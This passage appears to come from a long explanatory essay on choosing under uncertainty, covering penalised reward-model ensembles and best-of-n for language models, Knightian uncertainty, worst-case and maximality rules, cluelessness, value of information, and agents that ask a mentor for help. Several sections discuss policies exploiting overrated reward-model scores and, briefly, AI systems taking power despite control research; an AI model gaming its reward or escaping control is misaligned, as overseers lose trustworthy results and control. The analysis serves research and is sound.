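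| T | Robust score, exact | Mean − variance/(2T) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | −22 |

The ensemble's scores are far from normally distributed, so the simple formula fails at low temperatures, where it gives results below the lowest score from any member. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because it is hard to estimate much about the shape of a distribution beyond its mean and variance from a handful of scores.

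Subtracting the variance penalises wide error bars more than subtracting a fixed number of error bars does, because doubling an error bar quadruples its variance. It also fits one kind of risk aversion. If a chooser's satisfaction with a result r is −exp(−r/T), then m − σ²/(2T) is exactly the certain amount they would accept in place of a normally distributed result with mean m and standard deviation σ. Such a chooser would prefer the dune to the gate when T is below 6 million euros.

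Developers who already penalise distance from a reference policy can use the weight λ on that penalty as T. A weaker penalty on distance then means a stronger penalty on uncertainty, which is sensible because a policy that moves further is more likely to find overrated answers. But the two weights serve different purposes, and Hahami and colleagues tie them together only for simplicity. They also derive the same formula with a plus sign, m + σ²/(2T), from a Bayesian starting point without an opponent. The caution therefore comes from assuming an opponent, and the mathematics alone doesn't show that a chooser should be cautious.

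Their paper reports no new experiments. It cites a 2024 study by Coste and colleagues, in which cautious rules reduced the exploitation of reward models, and another by Eisenstein and colleagues, in which using the minimum of the ensemble's estimates could do worse than using their mean when the ensemble was small or its members made similar errors.

### Best-of-n with a penalty

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) trained a reward model on preferences from 1,500 people, allowing for some to be more reliable judges than others. They used a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Mistral to write 128 answers to each of 805 prompts. For each prompt, they calculated a confidence interval for every answer's score and chose the answer whose interval had the highest lower end. They then used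 a separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, to evaluate the chosen answers.

| n | Judge's score, plain best-of-n | Judge's score, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The penalty improved the result at every n. Liu and colleagues also added it to three other versions of best-of-n, and the penalised version did better in 17 of the 20 comparisons overall. The gains are small, and the paper gives no error bars for them. More importantly, the penalty did almost nothing to stop the decline. Plain best-of-n and the penalised version both lost about 50 points between n = 40 and n = 128.

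The intervals account only for the error that comes from having a limited number of human preferences. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. If the reward model is wrong in some other way, more preferences would narrow its error bars without making its scores more accurate.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found much larger effects from penalising unfamiliar answers. They trained a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. When the predictor does badly, the answer is probably unlike those it was trained on, so they used its squared error as the penalty. The answers came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but they also tested it on MATH-500, which is harder, and on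 BigBench-Hard, a set of other reasoning tasks. Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512, both in per cent.

| Answers chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| reward alone | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| reward minus penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
| smallest penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

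On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline. Yu and colleagues' figures still show accuracy dropping 1.5 points from its peak, although they write that it rises steadily with n. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer gave the best results on the other two tests. This method is not a lower confidence bound, because it contains no estimate of value. Even on GSM8K, the reward model added less than one point at n = 512.

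The penalty may have worked partly by favouring answers in the required format. In one of the researchers' examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that ignored the format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On another question, a short, correct answer in the required format rose from 976th to first. Favouring the required format is useful on tests that have one, but these examples don't show that the penalty measures the reward model's errors in general. An excellent answer to an unusual question could look just as unfamiliar as a bad one.

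### When the error bar is too small

The members of an ensemble often make the same mistakes, because they learn from the same people and usually start from the same language model. As with the fish studies, averaging doesn't remove a shared error, and the members' disagreement doesn't reveal it. If the shared error were 8 and each member's separate error were 6, as in those studies, five members would give an apparent error bar of about 2.7 when the real one was about 8.4. If all the members have learned to overrate long answers, a search will find long answers that they all score highly, and the penalty will barely lower those scores.

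The earlier straight-line model of mangrove planting, which recommended the one density at which the trees choke one another, is an extreme case. With unlimited data, all the straight lines in an ensemble would be identical, so there would be no disagreement to penalise. Penalising distance from the data would not help much either, because the researchers had planted at densities up to the maximum.

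Error bars are also noisy. If five members have independent normal errors, the spread of their scores is less than half as wide as it should be about 9 per cent of the time. Among thousands of candidates, many will therefore have an error bar that is much too narrow by chance, and the candidates with the highest penalised scores will tend to have both an overestimated value and an underestimated error bar.

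Better training doesn't necessarily fix this. Yu and colleagues tried larger predictors that had about half the error of the smaller ones, but accuracy at n = 512 was lower, at 78 to 80 per cent compared with 81 to 82 per cent. They think the larger predictors also learned to reproduce unfamiliar answers, which made the penalty too small for those answers.

The benefit of a mostly reliable error bar depends on the number of candidates. In the earlier example with 1 per cent duds, a penalty that removed 99 per cent of them would leave one candidate in 10,000 as a dud with a high score and a narrow error bar. The best number of candidates would rise from about 22 to about 900. With 100,000 candidates, however, a dud that the penalty missed would be chosen almost every time.

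## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be trusted

Penalising an option for uncertainty requires an error bar, and sometimes nobody can justify one. Suppose the coastal city is considering a new kind of floating storm barrier. The barrier will be worth 200 million euros if it works and will lose the city 100 million if it fails. The engineers will say only that its chance of success, p, lies between one sixth and two thirds. Its expected value is 300p − 100 million euros, which could be anywhere from −50 to 100 million. Repairing the old sea wall instead has an expected value of between 5 and 15 million, depending on how fast the wall is decaying.

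These are ranges of expected values, since the barrier's actual value will be either 200 million or −100 million. They give less information than an error bar on a normal curve, which implies that values near the estimate are more probable than distant ones. The engineers won't say that any probability in their range is more plausible than another. This is Knight's unmeasurable uncertainty, which decision theorists call Knightian uncertainty. They disagree about whether a rational chooser can ever face it.

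### One probability or many

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if they had a single probability for every event and maximised expected utility, where utility measures how much they value each result. One condition is that they can rank any two options. If the council values the repair at 10 million euros and cares only about averages, choosing the barrier makes sense only if p is above about 37 per cent. Whichever option the council chooses, it acts as if it had judged whether p is above that figure.

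In *Knightian uncertainty*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares defends using a single probability. He argues that nobody can decline to bet, because waiting and gathering information are also options that may turn out well or badly. In his view, people can admit that their probabilities are imprecise and expect to revise them, but when they act, they should treat this doubt like any other uncertainty.

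Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about how to do good under deep uncertainty, disagrees in *Cluelessness* (2026), arguing that having to choose doesn't give anyone a reason to choose one option over another. A council can choose by tossing a coin, but the toss gives no information about p. *Should you go with your best guess?* describes someone who has thought for a long time about whether a pause in AI development would make a catastrophe more or less likely. The evidence doesn't favour either answer, yet the two don't seem equally plausible. If forced to guess, this person would say "less likely", but the guess would feel arbitrary.

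Refusing to settle on a probability can mean turning down a sure gain. Elga (2010) uses a series of bets in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* to argue that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities. Suppose someone offers the council a bet that wins 15 euros if the barrier works and loses 10 if it fails, followed by a bet that wins 15 if it fails and loses 10 if it works. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5 euros. But given the engineers' range for p, the expected value could be as low as −5.8 euros for the first bet and −1.7 for the second. A council that judges each bet by its worst case refuses both. It can avoid this mistake if it knows that both bets are coming and judges them as a pair.

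Someone can refuse two bets separately but accept them together even when they know the probabilities. Soares would refuse to pay a million dollars for a bet that returns $2,000,001 if a coin lands heads, or for the same bet on tails, because losing a million would hurt him more than winning a million would help. But he would gladly take both bets together, since he would then be certain to gain a dollar.

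The case for using several probabilities is that a single one doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, imagine an oddly shaped object that can land on side A or B. Someone who knows nothing about it might give A a probability of 50 per cent. A friend then reports that it landed on A in half of 500 games. The probability is still 50 per cent, although the evidence for it is now far better. The statistician Peter Walley and others proposed representing such beliefs with a set of probabilities, which might run from 10 to 90 per cent at first and narrow towards 50 as reports come in.

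A single prior can also represent the difference. Someone who starts with every possible bias equally probable will raise their probability that the next throw lands on A from 50 to 67 per cent after seeing one A. After 500 evenly divided throws, one more A raises it only to 50.1 per cent.

Radzvilas and his co-authors tested which approach earns more. In each of 1,000 games, a computer player saw four more tosses of the same coin, whose bias it didn't know, and could then bet on heads, bet on tails or abstain. The stakes depended on a random number δ between 0 and 1, and heads was the better bet whenever its probability exceeded δ. One player used a single flat prior and maximised expected winnings, while the others used sets of priors with nine different decision rules. Across coins with a 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent chance of heads, the single-prior player earned significantly more on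 average. Some of the other players matched it on some coins, but none beat it. It was also better at avoiding net losses, because its early winnings covered later losses. The other players' sets of priors narrowed slowly, so they were still abstaining or betting wrongly when the data already favoured one side.

The test suited the flat prior, because the five coins were spread evenly across the possible biases and each toss gave information about the next. The city, by contrast, has no series of earlier floating barriers to learn from. Still, the result undermines the idea that abstaining is the safe choice. Sets of probabilities can do even worse if they include priors that barely change with evidence, because the sets may then hardly narrow at all.

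### What each rule recommends

A chooser with a set of probabilities needs a rule for using them to decide. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a formal basis for judging each option by its lowest expected value in the set. Another rule judges each option by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected values. A third judges each option by its regret, the most the chooser could lose by not having picked the other option. The table applies these rules to the barrier and the repair, in millions of euros.

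| Rule | Barrier | Repair | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the range | 25 | 10 | barrier |
| Best worst case | −50 | 5 | repair |
| 30% best case, 70% worst case | −5 | 8 | repair |
| 60% best case, 40% worst case | 40 | 11 | barrier |
| Smallest possible regret | 65 | 95 | barrier |
| Any undominated option | – | – | either |

The mixed rule switches from the repair to the barrier when the best case has a weight of about 39 per cent. That weight reflects how cautious the council wants to be, and the evidence does not determine it.

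The midpoint is less neutral than it looks because it depends on the scale. A probability between one sixth and two thirds corresponds to odds between 0.2 and 2. The midpoint of the odds is 1.1, which gives a probability of 52 per cent and a value of 57 million for the barrier, compared with 25 million from the midpoint of the probabilities. The barrier is the better choice on both scales here, but if the options were closer in value, the choice could depend on the scale.

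The rule in the last row, which philosophers call maximality, forbids an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. It permits both the barrier and the repair, because the barrier is worth more than the repair if p is high and less if p is low. It would forbid hiring a more expensive contractor for the same repair.

Permitting both options is different from calling them equally good. Suppose a grant adds a million euros to the barrier's value. If the barrier and the repair had been equally good, the barrier would now be better, but the rule still permits either. This exposes the council to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off for certain. The council could give up the barrier and its grant for the repair, then give up the repair for the barrier without the grant. The rule permits each swap on its own, but together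 they cost the council a million euros.

DiGiovanni replies that such arguments assume people should ignore their past choices and consider only what lies ahead. A council that remembers giving up the grant can refuse the second swap. This avoids the loss, but the reply has a drawback, because it is sensible to ignore the past when it doesn't affect future results.

### Whether worst-case choice is really cautious

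Soares objects that judging options by their lowest expected value doesn't protect people from bad outcomes. In his example, someone faces one of two boxes, without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B. In either box, drawer A has a 99 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Otherwise it pays $99,300 in the first box and $99,500 in the second, so its expected value is $3 or $5. Drawer B pays $2 in the first box and $10 in the second. The rule picks drawer A, because its lowest expected value is $3 and drawer B's is $2.

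If there are no trustworthy probabilities for the boxes, the worst-case rule compares $3 with $2 and recommends drawer A, which almost always loses $1,000. The rule accounts for uncertainty about which box it is, but values the gamble inside the box at its average payoff. Soares argues that caution belongs in the utilities. If losing $1,000 is worse for someone than the average suggests, the utilities should reflect that.

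The example is an objection to using the worst-case rule in place of ordinary risk aversion. It is a weaker objection to using both, because when utilities weigh large losses heavily, drawer A has a low expected utility in both boxes and the worst-case rule rejects it too.

In another of Soares's examples, a tennis match is already over, and a friend provides a complicated logical sentence that is true only if a player called Anabel won. Anyone who worked out the sentence would give her victory a probability of either 0 or 1. If a chooser's set of probabilities contains both, following the worst-case rule means refusing a bet at a billion to one on either player, because that player's probability of having won might be 0.

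There are two ways to avoid this result. The first is to leave 0 and 1 out of the set, which should contain only the probabilities that the present evidence supports. Someone who hasn't worked out the sentence has no evidence for certainty either way. The second is to toss a fair coin to decide which player to back, which works even if the set includes 0 and 1. The bet then has a 50 per cent chance of winning whoever won the match, so the worst-case rule accepts it.

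Soares concedes that the rule can be a useful habit for people, because they tend to be overconfident and confuse the expected case with the best case. He rejects it as an ideal because following it means assuming the world is hostile even when the evidence shows otherwise.

### How wrong the estimate can be

Ben-Haim, like the critics in the dispute over charities, asks where the prior for shrinkage would come from. His alternative, robust satisficing, starts from a result that the chooser needs and asks how wrong the estimates can be before an option might miss it:

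robustness = (estimate − required value) / error scale

If the answer is negative, the robustness is zero. The chooser picks the option with the highest robustness. Suppose the city needs its flood defence to be worth at least 30 million euros. With the earlier error bars as the scale, the levee's robustness is (40 − 30)/5, or 2, and the mangroves' is (45 − 30)/20, or 0.75. This calculation reverses the one for a lower confidence bound, starting from the required value and finding the number of error bars.

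The ranking depends on the requirement. The levee is more robust if the city needs less than about 38.3 million, and the mangroves are more robust if it needs more. If the city needs 42 million, the levee would fall short even if its estimate were exactly right. For the barrier and the repair, the switch comes at about 8.9 million, taking the middle of each range as the estimate and half its width as the error scale. The rule isn't always cautious, because a chooser who needs a large result has to gamble to get it. Ben-Haim also describes an opposite calculation, which looks for the option that could produce a windfall with the smallest favourable error.

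The error scales don't have to be true standard deviations, because only their relative size affects the ranking. If the errors are normal and the scales are right, the levee has a 98 per cent chance of reaching 30 million and the mangroves have a 77 per cent chance. If the real errors are three times as wide, the chances fall to 75 and 60 per cent, but the levee is still more likely to reach the target. Ben-Haim shows that ranking by robustness matches ranking by probability of success whenever the options' error distributions differ only in centre and width, even if nobody knows their shape.

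However, the match fails if only one option's scale is wrong. If the levee's true error scale were above 13.3 million, the mangroves would be the safer way to reach 30 million. Engineers are most likely to misjudge the scale of the newest option, which seriously limits a method meant for unfamiliar problems.

Choosing the option that looks most robust also favours options whose value has been overestimated. Among the two hundred mangrove designs truly worth 30 million each, the one with the highest estimate, about 85 million, would have an apparent robustness of about 2.75, although its true value only just meets the requirement.

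### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

So far the engineers have at least known what might happen. Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility only if that person could include it in the decision without further evidence or reflection. Someone can therefore be unaware of a possibility because they overlooked it or because science hasn't yet conceived of it. One of their current examples is solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by reducing the sunlight it absorbs. Even its supporters admit that its effects on a global scale are beyond today's knowledge.

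Some kinds of situation have produced more surprises than others, so people can often predict that they will discover a new possibility, even though they can't predict which one. Steele and Stefánsson argue that anticipating a surprise has fairly predictable effects on what someone should believe, and that ordinary Bayesian theory needs only moderate changes to account for these effects. An unexpected discovery, by contrast, can change beliefs radically and unpredictably.

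Suppose that ten of fifty earlier flood defences of new kinds had some major effect that nobody had listed beforehand, and that these effects cost 40 million euros on average. The council could subtract 20 per cent of 40 million, or 8 million, from the barrier's value without knowing what the next surprise will be. The midpoint would fall from 25 to 17 million, still above the repair's. The calculation assumes that the new barrier is as likely to have an unlisted major effect as the earlier defences were, which is hard to check for an untried design.

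### Whether unforeseen effects cancel

Many people skip such a correction and assume that unforeseen effects cancel out. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves defends this assumption for what she calls simple cases. Helping a stranger across the road delays a few people by some seconds, which may change who meets whom and which children are born. One of those children might become a tyrant, but refusing to help could produce a tyrant just as easily. The helper has no reason to think either outcome more likely, so she can treat the expected difference in unforeseen effects as zero.

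The unforeseen effects cancel only in expectation. If an action has 10,000 independent unforeseen effects, each worth +1 or −1 with equal probability, their total will typically be about 100 in either direction. A foreseen benefit of 5 is much smaller, but it is still a good reason to act, because the expected total is 5 with the action and 0 without it. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) argues that nobody can independently defend the principle of indifference, which this reasoning relies on, but that giving it up would mean giving up practical rationality altogether.

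Greaves's complex cases are harder, because there are reasons to expect one option's unforeseen effects to be systematically better than another's, reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. A storm barrier might encourage people to build houses on the low ground behind it. It might also teach engineers something that saves other cities. These effects don't mirror each other, so symmetry gives no reason to assume they cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the division into simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than Greaves thinks.

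The city could test the assumption against past records. The midpoints put the barrier 15 million euros ahead of the repair. Suppose the city has records of 25 comparable projects, whose unforeseen effects averaged zero with a standard deviation of 100 million. The average is then uncertain by about 20 million (100 divided by the square root of 25). The true average could easily be −20 million, which would put the repair ahead. The records are consistent with the effects cancelling out, but 25 are too few to support a lead of 15 million. Reducing the error to 5 million would take about 400. Someone with a prior centred on zero will keep zero as a best guess, while someone who works with a set of probabilities must include a range of averages on either side of zero.

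### When nothing can be compared

In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) draws a much stronger conclusion for people who want to improve the world impartially, counting every consequence however distant. DiGiovanni replaces the usual single expected value with a set of expected values. The chooser lists the known hypotheses and adds a catch-all for everything else. Each hypothesis covers many more specific scenarios, such as the different ways an AI system with the wrong goals might behave after taking power. The chooser gives each scenario a value and considers every defensible way to distribute probability among them. For two scenarios, these might include both 80 and 20 per cent and 20 and 80 per cent. One action is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under all these distributions.

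DiGiovanni's example is research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious damage even if their goals are bad. The research might reduce the risk that AI permanently takes power from people, but it might also make companies complacent or speed up AI development. His range for the change in this risk runs from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 1. He says he made the numbers up and sees no reason to choose narrower ranges. With similar ranges for the other outcomes, the total effect is positive under some probability distributions and negative under others.

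He thinks we can't rely on unknown effects cancelling out, because every discovery changes what we should expect from them. Suppose someone who favours campaigning for the welfare of digital minds learns that such a campaign might help hostile AI systems win public sympathy. This should affect what they expect from the possibilities they haven't discovered, but nobody can say by how much. The known hypotheses may also be a biased sample, because people who like taking action tend to think of reasons why it will help, and everyone's ideas depend on what they happen to have read.

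One objection is that no one fully understands small decisions either, yet people can still make a reasoned choice about a levee. DiGiovanni answers that a comparison fails only when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, and that for local goals people understand the main causes and have a record of success. That seems right for the levee's effect on one district over fifty years, though it doesn't settle how the levee affects the whole future. The argument is therefore much less of a problem for a city council than for someone trying to compare all consequences for all time.

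DiGiovanni's conclusion also depends on treating the ranges as final. A defender of best guesses would say that the made-up numbers reflect how little anyone knows, but that a small expected benefit is still a reason to act. DiGiovanni thinks any such number would be arbitrary. They agree about the evidence but disagree about whether a weakly supported guess can justify a choice.

### Worst case or random result

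Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, builds worst-case choice into a theory of learning. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything that could be observed, but an infra-Bayesian one can be incomplete. It might be only that the barrier holds against any surge below three metres. Formally, the hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the system values an option by its lowest expected value in that set. The theory's followers imagine an opponent called Murphy who arranges whatever the hypothesis leaves open. If the true distribution is in the set, the option is worth at least its calculated value on average.

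A system can also divide its confidence among several hypotheses and assume the worst within each. Suppose the barrier is worth between −50 and 20 million euros under one hypothesis and between 40 and 100 million under another. With equal weights, the barrier scores half of −50 plus half of 40, or −5 million, so the system chooses the repair, which scores 5 million. If evidence raises the weight of the more favourable hypothesis to 80 per cent, the barrier scores 22 million and the system chooses it instead. This partly answers Soares's complaint that worst-case choosers never learn that the world is friendly, although the system still assumes the worst about everything that a hypothesis leaves open.

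In *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)*, Dearnaley doubts that mistakes usually lead to the worst case. On a multiple-choice test with five answers per question, someone with faulty knowledge will drift towards the score expected from random guessing, about 20 per cent, and not towards zero, because getting every answer wrong requires knowing all the right ones. He expects mistaken actions to have much the same effect as random ones. Random explosions do great damage in a city, because almost any change makes a well-ordered place worse, but they might improve a minefield by clearing some of the mines.

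Dearnaley therefore suggests setting the value of acting at random to zero and assuming that Murphy moves results towards zero from either side. This resembles shrinkage, except that estimates move towards the result of acting at random. The rule is still pessimistic in most situations, because acting at random usually gives poor results.

The difference can be large. Suppose a design will be worth 100 million euros if its model is right, but the model has a 20 per cent chance of being badly wrong. Random building on the coast would lose 30 million, and the worst possible project would lose 500 million. If a wrong model leads to random building, the design's expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30, or 74 million. If it leads to the worst possible project, the expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500, or −20 million.

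Assuming the worst case is better when someone else, such as a dishonest contractor or a hacker, gains from the chooser's mistakes. Dearnaley's assumption suits ordinary ignorance about nature, since the forces that might make a sea wall fail do not respond to the chooser's mistakes. That assumption also agrees with Thomas and Kwa's result that heavy selection on independent errors lowers the value of the chosen option only to the average.

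But he also says that conditions much worse than random almost always require a capable optimiser with different goals, and a system with an incomplete proxy is such an optimiser. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, maximising the proxy drives every uncounted feature to its minimum, even if no one intends harm, while a random division of resources would leave some for each. It is therefore safer to assume that a powerful search with an incomplete objective will produce something close to the worst case for whatever the objective omits.

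### Rules that forbid everything and rules that forbid nothing

If the set of possible models is wide enough, every option has a terrible worst case. Soares points out that the real worst case of a bet is that it was a trick and everyone will suffer horribly, not that you lose the money. Someone who judges options by their worst cases and includes such possibilities will find every option unacceptable or equally bad. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* accepts that regulators sometimes can't assign probabilities and describes eliminating the worst case as tempting, but warns that doing so has serious problems.

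One reply is that doing nothing has a bad worst case too. If leaving the coast alone has an expected value of between −80 and −10 million euros, the worst-case rule prefers the repair to doing nothing. The other usual reply is to limit the set to models that the evidence still supports. This works, but whoever sets the limit may be making the decision. The worst-case rule rejects the barrier because the engineers set the lowest value of p at one sixth. If they had set it above 38 per cent, the barrier would have beaten even the repair's best case.

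Permissive rules have the opposite problem. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that maximality conflicts with many of the priorities that effective altruists have proposed, because the indirect effects of acting on them are hugely important and impossible to predict. Effective altruists want to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, so a rule that leaves those options unranked does not give them the guidance they want.

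DiGiovanni accepts that result and looks for guidance in principles that don't require anyone to add up all the consequences of an action, such as rules against dishonesty and virtues like compassion. Similarly, a council could treat the barrier and the repair as both permissible and let residents choose. This is a reasonable way to settle a public question, but it doesn't help someone who only wants to know which option will do more good.

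*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* considers a middle course, in which some permitted options have more justification than others. One simple version would measure the share of the set for which each option is better. If the repair is worth 10 million euros, the barrier is better for 60 per cent of the range between one sixth and two thirds, but if the range is measured in odds, the share is 79 per cent. Choosing a scale amounts to choosing a probability distribution over the set, which is what the engineers said they couldn't do. A commenter on the proposal raises a more basic doubt about whether a set of probabilities contains any useful information beyond the points on which all its members agree.

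The rules give different answers about the barrier only because the engineers' range for its chance of success is so wide. If they could narrow that range to between 40 and 60 per cent, the barrier would be worth between 20 and 80 million euros. Even its worst case would exceed the repair's best case of 15 million, so the barrier would be the choice under every rule in the table.

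## Testing, asking and keeping choices reversible

Before committing to the floating storm barrier, the city could build a short test section, which might narrow the estimated range for the barrier's chance of success. Learning more before deciding is often most useful for options that a cautious rule would reject.

### What a test is worth

The value of information is how much a test raises the expected value of the final choice, before subtracting the test's cost. Suppose one option is worth exactly 12, and the value of another, after any correction for the optimiser's curse, is normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20. Without a test, the first option is better by 2 in expected value.

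A perfect test would reveal the uncertain option's true value before the choice. There is a 46 per cent chance that this value is above 12, and it is then higher by 15.3 on average. The chooser switches in those cases and otherwise keeps the 12, so the test is worth 0.46 × 15.3, or about 7. In general,

value of a perfect test = σ[φ(d) − d(1 − Φ(d))], where d = |sure value − mean|/σ

Here σ is the error bar, φ(d) is the height of the standard normal curve at d, and Φ(d) is the area under the curve to the left of d. If the error bar were 2 instead of 20, the test would be worth only about 0.17. A wider error bar therefore makes an option more worth testing, even though it counts against the option when the chooser subtracts a penalty for uncertainty.

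An imperfect test is worth less because the chooser has to shrink its result. If the test has an error bar of s, the formula uses σ²/√(σ² + s²) in place of σ. Delay also makes a test less valuable. The last column assumes that waiting for the result reduces the chosen option's value by a tenth.

| Test | Value | Value with delay |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 7.0 | 5.1 |
| Error bar of 20 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
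| Error bar of 60 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

The chooser should pay for the test only if it costs less than these amounts. At a price of 2, the least accurate test would not be worth buying even with no delay.

The city's corrected estimates were 38 million euros for the levee and 33 million for the mangroves, with an error bar of 8.9 million on the mangroves. A perfect study of the mangroves would therefore be worth about 1.6 million. With the raw estimates of 40 and 45 million and an error bar of 20 million, the same study would seem worth 5.7 million. A city that skipped the correction could overpay for research and also choose the wrong scheme.

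A test is worth nothing if every possible result leads to the same choice. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar principle to AI agents that are unsure what a user wants. The agent should act if one action is acceptable under every possible preference. It should ask if each preference could be satisfied but no single action suits them all. If the request is impossible, it should propose the smallest permitted change to the constraints.

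Asking can also make a system careful when averaging does not. The Lavaland robot couldn't tell whether the true reward for lava was −10, 0 or +10. These averaged 0, so it had no reason to avoid lava. If it could ask before crossing, it would cross only when the answer was +10, and asking would be worth up to 3.3 points.

### Adding the error bar

Sometimes the easiest test is to try the option. In the example above, trying the uncertain option once yields 2 less on average than taking the sure one, so it isn't worth trying if there is only one choice to make. But if the chooser faces the same choice ten times and one trial reveals the option's true value, trying it first gives an expected total of 10 + 9 × 19, or about 181, compared with 120 from always taking the sure option.

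Many learning programs encourage such trials by ranking options by an upper confidence bound:

score = average result so far + k × σ/√N

N is the number of times the program has tried the option, and σ is the spread of individual results. The bonus shrinks with every trial. Without the bonus, the program might never retry a good option that did badly on its first trial.

The loss from this optimism is limited if each mistake is small. Suppose an option is worse than the best one by 2 per trial, individual results have a spread of 3, and k is 2. The bonus falls to 2 after about nine trials, so the program loses about 18 in total before it moves on. For a city planting a thousand small bays one after another, that would be a small loss in exchange for finding the best method. In practice k has to grow slowly with the number of trials, so that the program never gives up for good on an option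 that was merely unlucky.

If the first choice is final, the sure option is better. Ten rounds of it are worth 120, against an average of 100 for the uncertain option, and the gap grows with more rounds. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme version, the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which until it has tried one and can no longer switch.

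Some learners add the error bar to encourage exploration, while others subtract it to discourage novelty. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) based their cautious agent on an earlier optimistic one, which judged each plan by the best case among several models of the world. Their agent uses the worst case instead.

### Waiting before a choice that cannot be undone

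Waiting can sometimes provide information without a test. Suppose the storm barrier has an even chance of success, and would gain 200 million euros if it works and lose 100 million if it fails. Building it now is worth 50 million on average. In five years, an identical barrier in another city will show whether the design works. If the city waits, it can build the barrier if the design works and otherwise repair the old wall, which is worth 10 million. Waiting is then worth 105 million on average, so it is better than building now if the delay costs less than 55 million in storm damage and higher prices.

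Now suppose the city could remove a failed barrier soon after building it, at a loss of 20 million instead of 100 million, and then repair the wall. Building now would be worth 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × (10 − 20), or 95 million, and waiting would be better only if it cost less than 10 million. If the city couldn't wait at all, it should be willing to pay up to 45 million extra for a removable design. Shannon's bonus for legal moves in chess crudely rewards the same flexibility.

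The benefit of waiting comes entirely from what the city expects to learn. If nobody else is building such a barrier and the city plans no research, it will know no more in five years than it does now. Waiting can also cause irreversible losses, for instance if the marsh in front of the old wall washes away in the meantime.

### When to ask someone

An AI agent can often get information by asking a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simple rule for when it should. If p is the probability that the agent's decision is right, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of an error. Asking costs the person's time. The agent should therefore act when

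p > 1 − (cost of asking)/(cost of an error)

If an error is four times as bad as having to ask a question, the agent should act without asking when it is more than 75 per cent sure. This holds only if the person always answers correctly. If the person is wrong 10 per cent of the time, asking can also lead to an error, and the threshold falls to 65 per cent.

If an error is 10,000 times as bad as having to ask a question, an agent with a perfect adviser should act without asking only when it is at least 99.99 per cent sure. Checking whether the agent is calibrated at that level would take tens of thousands of similar decisions, which nobody has for a rare disaster. Theorists have therefore looked for guarantees that don't depend on a single stated probability.

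### Guarantees for an agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's agent has a mentor, a person or trusted program that can choose an action in its place. The agent starts with a countable set of models of the world and gives each some probability. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, then finds the plan with the best worst case among them. It also draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities. The mentor chooses the action if following the mentor looks better than the agent's own plan by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst case of zero.

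The guarantees assume that the agent's models include the true world and the mentor's actual policy. Under that assumption, the agent does at least as well as the mentor in the long run, and its probability of asking falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter don't show how fast it falls.

Their safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event within a specified class of complexity, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time without the mentor is at most

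(1 − β)/(c × w)

Here w is the agent's initial probability for the true model, and c compares w with the agent's initial probability for a "doom" model, which is identical to the true one except that all reward stops forever once the event happens. Before the event, both models make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour either. If β is high enough, the doom model stays in the set the agent considers, and any plan that causes the event at the next step has a worst case of zero. The designers don't need to describe the event or even think of it.

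The required caution can be extreme. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, keeping the risk below 1 per cent means β can differ from 1 by no more than one part in 100 billion. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor act for a while first could raise w substantially, though it would not change c. The result also applies to beneficial events, so the agent would leave most real innovations to its mentor. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the calculations are intractable except for very simple sets of models.

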